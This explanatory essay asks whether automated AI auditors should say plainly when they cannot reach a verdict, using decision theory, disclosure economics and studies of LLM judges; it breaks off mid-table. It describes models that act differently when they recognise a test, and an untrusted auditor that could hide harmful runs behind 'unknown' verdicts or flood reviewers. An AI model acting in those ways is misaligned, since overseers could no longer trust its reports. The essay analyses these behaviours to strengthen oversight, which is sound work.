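# Should automated auditors of AI systems say plainly when they do not know?

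## Automated auditors and the ways they can fail to know

An automated auditor is an AI system or computer program that judges the behaviour or outputs of another AI system. People use such auditors mainly because AI systems produce far more text than anyone can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the independent evaluator METR investigated after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). It spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them, and warned in its findings that it had delegated heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents".

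Five kinds of auditor recur in the research:

- An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that rates or compares the outputs of other models. In the account by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, it takes in an output, rating instructions and a list of permitted answers, and returns one of the answers.
- A monitor watches an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools. It takes in the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, explain, and returns a flag or a suspicion score.
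- An investigator agent takes in a question about a model, along with tools for probing that model, and returns a written finding.
- An activation oracle takes in another model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) and a question in ordinary language. It returns an answer in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used oracles to recover secret words that other models had learned to conceal.
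- A trace detector takes in the record of an agent's run and returns a label, such as "verified its result", by a fixed rule. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested several.

Real systems combine these. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers that start with simple probes of a model's activations, continue with a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, and end with automated investigation and a human response. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call AI monitors the main oversight of developers' internal agents. A verdict can matter a great deal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that a detection can trigger automated safeguards or human review.

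### Six sources of ignorance

An auditor may be unable to reach a sound verdict for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| Why the auditor cannot tell | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is balanced | An agent deleted a backup; one message authorises the deletion and another forbids it | Human judgement, or further evidence |
| The evidence is missing | The log of the agent's commands never uploaded | Recovering the log |
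| The auditor did not look everywhere | An investigator agent read 200 of 1,300 transcripts and found no sabotage | A longer search |
| The question does not apply | A detector looks for recovery from a tool error in a run where no tool failed | Dropping the question for that run |
| The standard allows several right answers | A joke is offensive by one audience's norms and harmless by another's | A clearer standard, or room to record both answers |
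| The evidence cannot be trusted | A model behaved well in a test that it had identified as a test | Evidence of another kind |

An LLM judge can rule for one side of a claim even after listing evidence for both. In one experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with the list available to them. Their instructions allowed a verdict for neither side. When a judge still ruled for one side despite mixed evidence, its list usually included the counterevidence. This was less common for two open-weight judges: one had listed the counterevidence in 27 of 58 such cases and the other in 13 of 37.

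When evidence is missing, judges usually decline to give a verdict, but not always. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested judges on 300 claims, withholding the relevant evidence and supplying only material written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still decided 43 of the claims, and one with 27 billion decided 21. Of these verdicts, 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the reference answer. The judges may have been drawing on facts from their training. An auditor of last night's agent run mostly cannot do this, because its training data cannot describe that run, so its guesses would probably be less accurate.

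A limited search is harder to spot, because a case can look unanswerable when the auditor has only missed the evidence. Adeniji and colleagues gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values. One of their detectors scanned the 30 steps after each wrong value to see whether the agent had used it or replaced it. If neither the wrong value nor the right one reappeared, the detector returned "inconclusive". This happened in 12 of 17 events with one model and 56 of 155 with another, and the researchers classed these events as impossible to resolve from the trace. They then extended the detector to recognise values inside longer expressions and values that the agent restated in prose. On the same traces, the inconclusive events fell to 2 of 17 and 6 of 155, so most of the evidence had been in the traces already.

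Monitors can also miss cases. In its work on models that cheat in evaluations, AISI checked its monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. It presents the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. A count of zero from such a monitor doesn't establish that no cheating occurred.

Some questions rest on a false assumption, such as that one of the listed answers is correct. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested how models handle such questions, using a legal task in which a model must pick the court holding that supports a citation. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of 5,314 items, so that no listed holding was right. Six generative language models still picked one in 38% to 86% of those items. Four other models were built to return a probability for each option, and the most cautious of them picked a holding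 in 30% of those items.

More evidence cannot settle a question when the standard permits several answers. Guerdan and colleagues note that whether a text counts as "toxic" can depend on cultural context, and that raters can reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is "helpful". They distinguish forced choice, where the rater must pick one option, from a response set, where the rater picks every option that is reasonable. If the options are Yes and No, a response set can be Yes, No, or both, but forced choice leaves out "both". Adding a "Maybe" restores it, provided that the instructions define "Maybe" as "both answers are reasonable" and raters use it for nothing else. Leaving it out can affect which model is chosen as a judge. When the researchers compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the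 one selected by their own method, which allows for several right answers.

Untrustworthy evidence is perhaps the most awkward case, because a record can be complete and point to one conclusion, yet still mislead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that offers a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. An auditor that saw only the labelled runs of Fable 5.2 would have had accurate transcripts but a poor guide to the model's conduct elsewhere, and reading more transcripts from the same test would not have helped. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation,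 argues that this awareness of being tested undermines evaluations as evidence, and expects it to become harder to detect as models improve.

### What output formats lose

Many auditors return a score or one of a few ordered labels. A hedged category is a score or label between the clear verdicts, such as "possibly", "somewhat concerning" or 5 out of 10. It can mean mild evidence of wrongdoing or no evidence either way.

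Suppose a monitor scores agent runs for suspicion from 0 to 100 and gives two runs a 50. In the first, the monitor read the full record and found that the agent had copied a file of passwords, but also that a user request could plausibly have covered the copying. In the second, the logs were missing, so the monitor returned the middle of the scale. The reviewer sees the same score for both, even though judging the first run requires someone who knows what the user was entitled to request, and judging the second requires the missing logs. Escalating every score above 60 would let both runs pass, while escalating every score above 40 would send both to a person, who would find nothing to review in the second. The agent might also have caused the logs to be missing, and a score of 50 would hide that evidence.

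A scale already in use has a similar ambiguity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scoring guide for an Anthropic audit in which an investigator examines a model's internal states and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. One score rates whether the model internally treats the situation as a test and acts on that. A 1 means that the state is absent, and a 6 or higher means that it shaped something the model did. Scores from 2 to 5 mean either that the evidence for the state is weak or that the state is present but unconnected to the model's actions, and somebody who receives a 4 cannot tell which. Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher, which was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, but that figure does not separate the two possibilities among the remaining transcripts.

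Even when an auditor's verdict is that it cannot tell, readers may not know what produced that verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines 33 cases in which a fact-checking system returned "not enough information". In 15 of them, the LLM judge had declined to decide. In the other 18, it had decided, but a validation rule meant to ensure that every verdict rests on a traceable passage had overridden it. The final accuracy figures made the judge look overcautious, and the researchers found the cause only by recording its verdict before and after validation. A missing verdict also need not mean that the auditor doesn't know. When Hall and Thompson tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, both models refused to label the logs.

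Some formats preserve more information. *ABF-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that trace stolen cryptocurrency, uses a verifier with three outputs. A claim is valid if the cited records support it, invalid if they contradict it, and indeterminate otherwise, chiefly when records are missing but nothing contradicts the claim. A failed lookup therefore never counts as evidence that a payment did not happen. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) describes a verifier for records of exchanges between AI agents that first checks whether the record is intact. It rejects a corrupted record and returns "inconclusive" for one that is intact but incomplete, which keeps possible tampering separate from missing information. However, "inconclusive" still covers both insufficient and ambiguous evidence. Besides an extra label, Adeniji and colleagues want each label to come with its supporting evidence, a note on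 whether the question applied, and a note on whether something cut the run short.

### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Three measures describe how well an auditor handles cases it may get wrong. Calibration is how closely the auditor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The table shows ten invented cases.

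| Case | Auditor's verdict | Stated confidence | Truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | 80% | Harmless | Right |
| 2 | Harmful | 80% | Harmful | Right |
| 3 | Harmless | 80% | Harmless | Right |
| 4 | Harmful | 80% | Harmless | Wrong |
| 5 | Harmless | 80% | Harmless | Right |
| 6 | Harmless | 60% | Harmful | Wrong |
| 7 | Harmful | 60% | Harmful | Right |
| 8 | Harmless | 60% | Harmless | Right |
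| 9 | Harmful | 60% | Harmless | Wrong |
| 10 | Harmless | 60% | Harmless | Right |

This auditor is well calibrated. It is right in four of the five cases where it states 80%, and in three of the five where it states 60%. If it gives a verdict every time, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 3 in 10. If it abstains (withholds its verdict) whenever confidence is below 70%, coverage drops to 50% and selective risk to 1 in 5. Giving verdicts only above a confidence threshold is called selective prediction. The drawback is that cases 6 to 10, including the harmful case 6, go unexamined unless somebody deals with them.

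Good calibration does not guarantee that a confidence threshold will help. An auditor that stated 70% confidence in each of ten cases and got seven right would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its errors from its correct verdicts. Confidence also does not show why an auditor is unsure, since a score of 60% might come from conflicting messages or from a half-empty log.

Selective risk also means little unless coverage is reported with it. On a chemistry task, Adeniji and colleagues found that the software serving one model often failed to process the model's requests to its tools, which ended the run. Counting those runs as wrong answers gave the model an accuracy of 52%, even though the software was at fault. On the runs that the software served correctly, accuracy was 97%, with coverage of 53%. Readers given only the 97% figure would not know that it excludes nearly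 half the runs.

### Three parts of the question

When the evidence does not settle a case, an auditor can return its best guess, a hedged category or a verdict of "unknown". The best option for human oversight depends on three things that can fail separately.

One question is whether the auditor can recognise when it does not know. To do so, something in its output or internal state must differ between the cases it can settle and the cases it cannot. If the monitor in the example above computes its 50 the same way with and without logs, no change to the report form will help.

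An auditor can also register that it does not know something and fail to report it. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* wrote down evidence on both sides and then returned a verdict for one. Training also matters. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their activation oracles to express uncertainty, and observed that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

The last question is whether reviewers act better when the auditor reports "unknown". A reviewer who learns that the logs are missing may go and find them, but may also close the case or take "unknown" as a mild accusation. How people interpret a middling score also needs to be tested by experiment. The benefit should be judged by how many harmful runs the reviewer stops and how many harmless ones the reviewer holds up, for a given amount of work.

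## The theory of when to withhold a verdict

In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, a verdict of "unknown" is an action that carries some loss. An auditor should abstain when that loss is smaller than the expected loss from its best guess. To apply this rule, somebody has to estimate the loss from a wrong verdict, and the auditor needs a fair idea of how likely it is to be wrong.

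### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstaining in 1970. The rule was for pattern recognition systems, programs that sort inputs such as images of letters into classes. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the underlying model, which assigns no penalty to a right answer, a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, and a penalty of d, a number between 0 and 1, to abstaining.

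Suppose the likelier answer has probability p of being right, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and abstaining carries a penalty of d. The expected penalty for giving the likelier answer is 1 − p. Abstaining has the lower penalty when 1 − p is greater than d, which means when p is less than 1 − d. If d is 0.2, the program should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%. Guessing that answer then carries an average penalty of at most 0.5, so abstaining is never the better choice if its penalty, d, is above 0.5.

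The auditor with ten invented cases illustrates the rule. It made one error in the five cases where it was 80% confident and two in the five where it was 60% confident. If each error carries a penalty of 1 and each abstention a penalty of d, answering all ten cases gives a total penalty of 3. Abstaining on the five less certain cases gives 1 + 5d, which is lower whenever d is below 0.4, the auditor's chance of error on those five cases.

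For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of the probability of "yes". The program answers "no" if this probability is below d, answers "yes" if it is above 1 − d, and abstains in between. The decision depends only on which range the probability falls in. If d is 0.2, the program answers "yes" at both 88% and 96%. A monitor can therefore misjudge a probability without making a worse decision, as long as its estimate falls in the correct range.

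### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

Chow's rule in this simple form charges the same for every error, which rarely suits monitoring. Suppose that clearing a harmful run costs 100, flagging a harmless run costs 10, and a human review that settles the case costs 4. If p is the probability that the run is harmful, the monitor has three options:

- Clearing the run costs 100p on average.
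- Flagging the run costs 10(1 − p) on average.
- Escalating the run to a reviewer costs 4, whatever p is.

Clearing has a lower expected loss than escalating when 100p is less than 4, so when p is below 0.04. Flagging has a lower expected loss than escalating when 10(1 − p) is less than 4, so when p is above 0.6. Between 0.04 and 0.6, escalating has the lowest expected loss.

| Probability of harm | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cost of escalating | Cheapest option |
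|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 4 | Clear |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 4 | Escalate |
| 30% | 30 | 7 | 4 | Escalate |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 4 | Escalate |
| 80% | 80 | 2 | 4 | Flag |

The range for review is not centred on 50%. A run with a 10% probability of harm is probably harmless, yet clearing it carries more than twice the expected loss of reviewing it. If no reviewer is available, the monitor should flag every run with a probability of harm above 1 in 11, or about 9%, because 100p then exceeds 10(1 − p). "Best guess" is therefore ambiguous between 9% and 50%, where "harmless" is the likelier verdict but "harmful" has the lower expected loss.

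A hedged category such as "somewhat concerning" works under this scheme only if every run given that label should be handled the same way. If the label covers runs rated anywhere from 2% to 30%, the reader cannot tell which ones to clear.

The costs are uncertain, and the cost of a missed harm is probably the hardest to estimate. In this example, an error in that estimate affects only the lower limit. If a missed harm costs 200 instead of 100, escalation starts at 2%, and if it costs 50, escalation starts at 8%. The upper limit stays at 60% because it depends only on the costs of a false alarm and a review.

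The range shrinks as review becomes more expensive. It also shrinks if reviewers make mistakes, because escalating then adds the risk of a wrong verdict to the cost of review. If reviewers misjudge the same share e of harmful and harmless runs, escalating costs 4 + e × (100p + 10(1 − p)).

| Cost of a review | Share of reviews that are wrong | Escalate when the probability of harm is between |
|---|---|---|
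| 4 | 0% | 4% and 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 6% and 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 8% and 20% |
| 4 | 5% | 4.7% and 38% |
| 4 | 10% | 5.5% and 26% |
| 4 | 20% | 7.3% and 14% |

If reviewers make no mistakes, the range in which the monitor should withhold a verdict disappears once a review costs more than about 9.1. If a review costs 4, the range disappears once reviewers are wrong more than 28% of the time. Reviewers' mistakes lower the upper limit of the range much more than they raise the lower one, because a reviewer who wrongly clears a probably harmful run causes a loss of 100 that a simple flag would have avoided. The case for unknown verdicts therefore depends partly on how accurate the reviewers are.

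Reviewers may also lack the time to check every case in the range. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises total cost while capping the share of cases on which a program abstains. In the monitor example, where a review costs 4, a cap favours the cases where a review saves most. At 50%, flagging costs 5, so a review saves 1. At 9%, clearing costs 9 and flagging costs 9.1, so a review saves 5. A team with little time would save more by starting with the runs near 9%, although many people would probably start with those near 50%.

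All of this assumes the monitor's probabilities are right. Suppose it gives a 3% probability of harm to each run in a group where 8% are harmful. It clears them at an average cost of 8 each, when a review would have cost 4. *Abstaining Classification* notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which would help with a monitor that is overconfident when it calls runs harmless but accurate when it calls them harmful.

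Developers can also choose thresholds from past results instead of trusting the monitor's stated probabilities. One method uses the ROC curve, which plots, for every threshold, the share of harmful runs that a monitor catches against the share of harmless runs that it flags. The developer picks the two points on the curve that give the lowest total loss. *Abstaining Classification* reports that earlier studies found this method better than Chow's rule on real data, though the two are equivalent in theory. Other methods set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with a specified probability. All these methods need past cases with known answers, and a developer that monitors for rare harms may have few harmful cases.

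Chow's rule is still the benchmark for newer methods. For example, *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) proves that a method using ratios of probability densities can reproduce the rule for any abstention penalty.

### When more evidence is worth its price

A number alone does not show what would settle a case, as the two runs with a suspicion score of 50 illustrated, or how much settling it would cost. For example, two runs might each have a 30% probability of being harmful. One lacks its command log, which would settle the case and costs 1 to fetch. The other has a complete record with conflicting messages, so it needs a human review at a cost of 4.

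Suppose that 100 such runs arrive and that half of them have missing logs:

- Flagging all of them costs 700 on average.
- Sending all of them to a reviewer costs 400.
- Trying to fetch a log for every run, then reviewing the 50 runs where this does not help, costs 300.
- Fetching the 50 missing logs and sending the other 50 runs straight to a reviewer costs 250.

Only the last option requires the monitor to report why it cannot tell. Knowing the reason improves the result by 150 over reviewing everything, even though the probabilities are the same.

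Decision theorists define the value of evidence as the expected loss from the best action now minus the expected loss from the best action after seeing the evidence. For the run with the missing log, the best action now is a review, which has an expected loss of 4. If the log settles the case, the loss afterwards is 0, so the log is worth 4, compared with a loss of 1 from obtaining it.

Evidence can be worth gathering even if it does not settle the case. Suppose the log would lower the probability of harm to 2% in six cases out of ten and raise it to 72% in the other four. These average to 30%, as they must if the original figure was sound. At 2% the monitor would clear the run, with an expected loss of 2, and at 72% it would flag the run, with an expected loss of 2.8. The average loss is 2.32. Consulting the log adds 1, for a total of 3.32, which is still less than the loss from a review.

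But if the log could only move the probability to 20% or 40%, it would be worthless, because the monitor would escalate the run in either case and pay 5 instead of 4. An auditor that keeps searching just to make its probability more precise can waste money like this.

The attempt to get the evidence may also fail. If a failed attempt leads to a review, trying first has an expected loss of 1 plus 4 times the chance of failure. This is less than the loss of 4 from going straight to a review if the attempt succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt provides no information about the run, which is false if it failed because the agent deleted the log.

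A bare "unknown" also leaves out information. Suppose another run has a missing log but only a 0.5% probability of harm, because the agent had no access to anything sensitive. Clearing it has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss assigned to fetching the log. A reader who receives only "unknown" might spend the same effort on this run as on one with a 30% probability of harm. The reader needs the probability to judge whether the case deserves attention, and the reason for the uncertainty to judge what to do about it.

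### Grading that rewards guessing

An auditor might not follow these rules even if it could. Developers train and select language models partly by their test scores, and most tests discourage answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth used a scale from 1 to 10 on which "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

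Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "unknown" both score 0. A guess therefore never scores worse than "unknown", and it scores better whenever it is right. However unsure the model is, at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct, so the model always maximises its expected score by answering.

The effect shows up when developers compare models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy alone.

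A penalty for wrong answers can make "unknown" the better choice. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "unknown" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model answers with confidence p, its expected score is p − L(1 − p), which is above 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering score better than "unknown" only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets L to t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%.

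For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) This gives the following expected scores.

| Confidence in the answer | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Score for "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0 |

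The grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for "unknown" and 0 for a wrong answer. Abstaining then scores 0.25 less than a right answer, so d in Chow's rule is 0.25, and the rule is to abstain when confidence is below 1 − 0.25, or 75%.

Penalties for errors are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring, so that the model can adjust to the penalty. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but still so rarely that all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. So telling an auditor how its mistakes will be penalized would probably help,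 but it may still guess too much.

The same experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the questions did not mention scoring, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the method raised all four models' scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

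These were factual questions, but the same incentive applies to audits. A developer rewards guessing if it picks a monitor by its accuracy on labelled transcripts, or an investigator agent by how often it names the right hidden behaviour. Kalai and colleagues concede that stated penalties make a test less realistic, because ordinary users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. This matters less for auditors, since a developer writes the auditor's instructions and can state the penalties in them.

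A single penalty for all errors is too crude for monitoring, though. With a penalty of 3, a monitor does best to abstain when the probability of harm is between 25% and 75%. In the example with losses of 100 for a missed harm, 10 for a false alarm and 4 for an "unknown" that goes to review, the right range is 4% to 60%. A monitor graded with the single penalty would clear a run with a 20% probability of harm, for an expected loss of 20, when the loss from a review is 4. It would also send a run at 70% to review, when flagging it would have an expected loss of only 3. Grading the monitor with the actual losses would correct both decisions.

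The penalty for "unknown" matters as much as the other penalties. If an auditor loses points for errors, gains none for correct verdicts and loses none for "unknown", it can get a perfect score by never giving a verdict. A grader who wants to discourage guessing can easily create an auditor that abstains on every difficult case and leaves the work to people. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing a model at several thresholds and comparing its accuracy and error rates. The same test would show whether an auditor abstains in response to the stakes or regardless of them.

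### When "unknown" could be a cover

So far the auditor has had no stake in what the reader concludes, but economists have also studied informed parties who do have one. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who may be silent or vague but cannot lie, because buyers can check any statement after the sale. The seller offers a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by announcing "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers always assume the lowest number that fits the statement, the seller does best to reveal the true one.

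Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom notes that this depends on the strong assumption that buyers can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know".

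Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers withhold information that would move the share price. In Dye's model, managers may have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so investors cannot treat silence as proof of bad news. Managers with good news announce it, while those with bad news stay silent so that investors may think they are uninformed.

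Grossman's apples can show how well this works. Suppose that every number of apples is equally likely and that one seller in four has not counted them. In equilibrium, sellers who have counted fewer than about 33 apples stay silent. They make up a quarter of all sellers, as do those who have not counted, so half of the silent sellers are hiding a low count. Boxes in the first group hold about 17 apples on average and those in the second hold 50, so buyers pay a silent seller for about 33. Silence therefore benefits a seller who has counted 20 apples but not one who has counted 40.

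If only one seller in 100 has not counted, the cut-off falls to about 9 apples, and nine out of ten silent sellers are hiding a low number. Silence hides a low number well only where ignorance is common, as it is in auditing.

The worry applies to an untrusted auditor, meaning one that may act to shield the audited system from blame. Such an auditor could detect harmful behaviour and return "unknown". Unlike Grossman's seller, it could also falsely return "harmless". But if the harm comes to light later, a verdict of "harmless" is plainly wrong, whereas it is hard to show that an auditor that returned "unknown" had detected the harm. This is a reason to force a verdict, since a forced verdict leaves a record that people can check. That benefit has to be weighed against the guesses an honest auditor would make under the same rule.

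Suppose that an auditor examines 1,000 runs, of which 50 are harmful, and that the evidence is insufficient for a tenth of the harmful runs and a tenth of the harmless ones. An honest auditor returns 100 unknowns, of which 5 are harmful. An untrusted auditor that also hides 20 other harmful runs by labelling them "unknown" returns 120, of which 25 are harmful. The totals are similar, but the share of unknowns that are harmful rises from 5% to 21%. A reader would be right to treat "unknown" as mild evidence of harm when it comes from the untrusted auditor, but not when it comes from the honest one, whose unknowns are harmful no more often than runs in general.

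How much the auditor gains by feigning ignorance depends on what happens to its unknowns. If a competent reviewer examines every one, the auditor gains nothing by hiding a harmful run among them, because the reviewer will find it. Using the figures above, reviewing all 120 gives a total loss of 480, compared with 2,500 in missed harm from clearing them all. Feigning ignorance helps the auditor when reviewers are too few, when they cannot settle the cases, or when they treat "unknown" as permission to move on. An untrusted auditor could also overwhelm the reviewers by returning more unknowns than they can read.

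Requiring an auditor to give a reason for answering "unknown" makes ignorance harder to feign. It is difficult to check what an auditor knows, but a simple program can check a reason such as "the command log for this run is missing." This partly restores Milgrom's condition that readers can detect withholding. However, a reason such as "the evidence is balanced" still takes a person to assess, so an auditor with something to hide would choose that one. A true reason can also conceal a problem, for example if the log is missing because the audited agent deleted it. Even so, an honest auditor loses little by giving a reason, and the reader needs one to decide what to do next.

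A program cannot verify some of an auditor's reasons for answering "unknown", but a reviewer can check a sample of those answers. The reviewer gets the same evidence that the auditor had and tries to reach a verdict. If the reviewer can easily settle many of the cases, the auditor is overusing "unknown", whether from excessive caution or from an interest in the outcome. The reviewer can stop relying on the auditor without establishing which. The sample must be random, because an auditor that chose the cases could leave out those that would reveal the overuse.

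Random sampling is much better at catching an auditor that hides runs repeatedly than one that hides a single run. In the example with 120 unknowns, a random sample of 12 would include at least one of the 20 hidden runs about 90% of the time. If the auditor had hidden only one run, leaving 101 unknowns, a sample of 12 would catch it about 12% of the time. Penalties can partly compensate for a low chance of detection. If the auditor gains 1 from each hidden run that goes unchecked and reviewers check one unknown in ten, hiding is no longer worthwhile once the loss from being caught exceeds 9. This assumes that the auditor responds to penalties, and one missed run might do more harm than any later penalty could undo. People should review every "unknown" when a single run could do that much damage.

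## LLM judges that abstain to keep their error rate below a limit

Chow's rule works only with accurate probabilities, which LLM judges rarely supply. Newer methods work with any confidence score. They compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a few hundred cases (the calibration set) and find a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit, such as 10%. The judge abstains when its confidence is below the threshold. Most of this work concerns pairwise judging, in which a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. An error is usually a verdict that differs from the human label.

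### Where a judge's confidence comes from

A developer can get a confidence score from a judge in four main ways:

- A stated number: the prompt asks the judge how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The answer probability: a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, so the developer can compare the probability of "A" with that of "B".
- Agreement over samples: the developer runs the judge several times with varied prompts and measures how far the verdicts agree.
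- Agreement after a swap: the developer shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so a verdict that flips with the order deserves little confidence.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared all four on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preference labels. It used Llama-3.1-70B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 as judges, but tested agreement over samples only on the two smallest. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score would get 50%.

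| Source of confidence | Calibration error (percentage points) | Correct verdict ranks above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 10 to 19 | 45% to 50% |
| Answer probability | 19 to 24 | 66% to 74% |
| Agreement over samples | 17 to 18 | 59% to 60% |
| Agreement after a swap | 14 to 17 | 69% to 78% |

The judges were overconfident. When a simple rule accepted every verdict with an answer probability of at least 90%, 18% to 25% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, depending on the judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo was also overconfident. Its answer probabilities had a calibration error of 22 points on a test where it matched the human majority 72% of the time. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap between confidence and accuracy may be different for current models.

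The stated confidence scores had a smaller calibration error than the answer probabilities for every judge. But they were no higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, so they were useless for deciding when to abstain.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* introduced a method that combines a better confidence score with a statistical test. The score comes from Simulated Annotators, which prompts the judge five times. Each prompt contains five example comparisons with one human annotator's choices, so that the judge imitates a different person each time. The resulting probabilities are then averaged, which moves the result towards 50% when the simulated annotators disagree.

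This cut GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 22 points to 10. Most of the gain seems to have come from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating real people, because the error was still only 11 points when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones.

To choose the threshold, the method uses fixed sequence testing:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 99.9% confidence, and find the calibration cases that pass it.
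2. Count how many of the judge's verdicts on those cases disagree with the human label.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate that holds with 90% confidence.
4. If the bound is within the limit, lower the threshold and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound protects against a lucky sample. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts disagree with the human label, the observed rate is 5% and the bound is about 9%, which passes a limit of 10%. With 6 disagreements, the bound is just over 10%, so the threshold fails. Stricter limits require more labels. Even if the judge makes no errors, a limit of 10% requires at least 22 accepted cases, and a limit of 1% requires at least 230.

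The guarantee is that if many developers each drew their own calibration set and chose a threshold this way, at least 90% of them would get a judge whose accepted verdicts on new cases disagree with people no more often than the limit allows. Up to 10% may have drawn a misleading sample, and they would have no way of knowing.

The method also saves money by arranging judges in a cascade. Each case goes first to Mistral-7B, a cheap model. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 also falls below its threshold, to GPT-4 Turbo. The system abstains if GPT-4 Turbo is not confident enough either. Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on summaries of online posts and on chatbot conversations, randomly splitting the data into calibration and test cases 1,000 times.

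| Test | Target agreement | Coverage of the cascade | Splits in which the cascade met the target | Splits in which GPT-4 met it without abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
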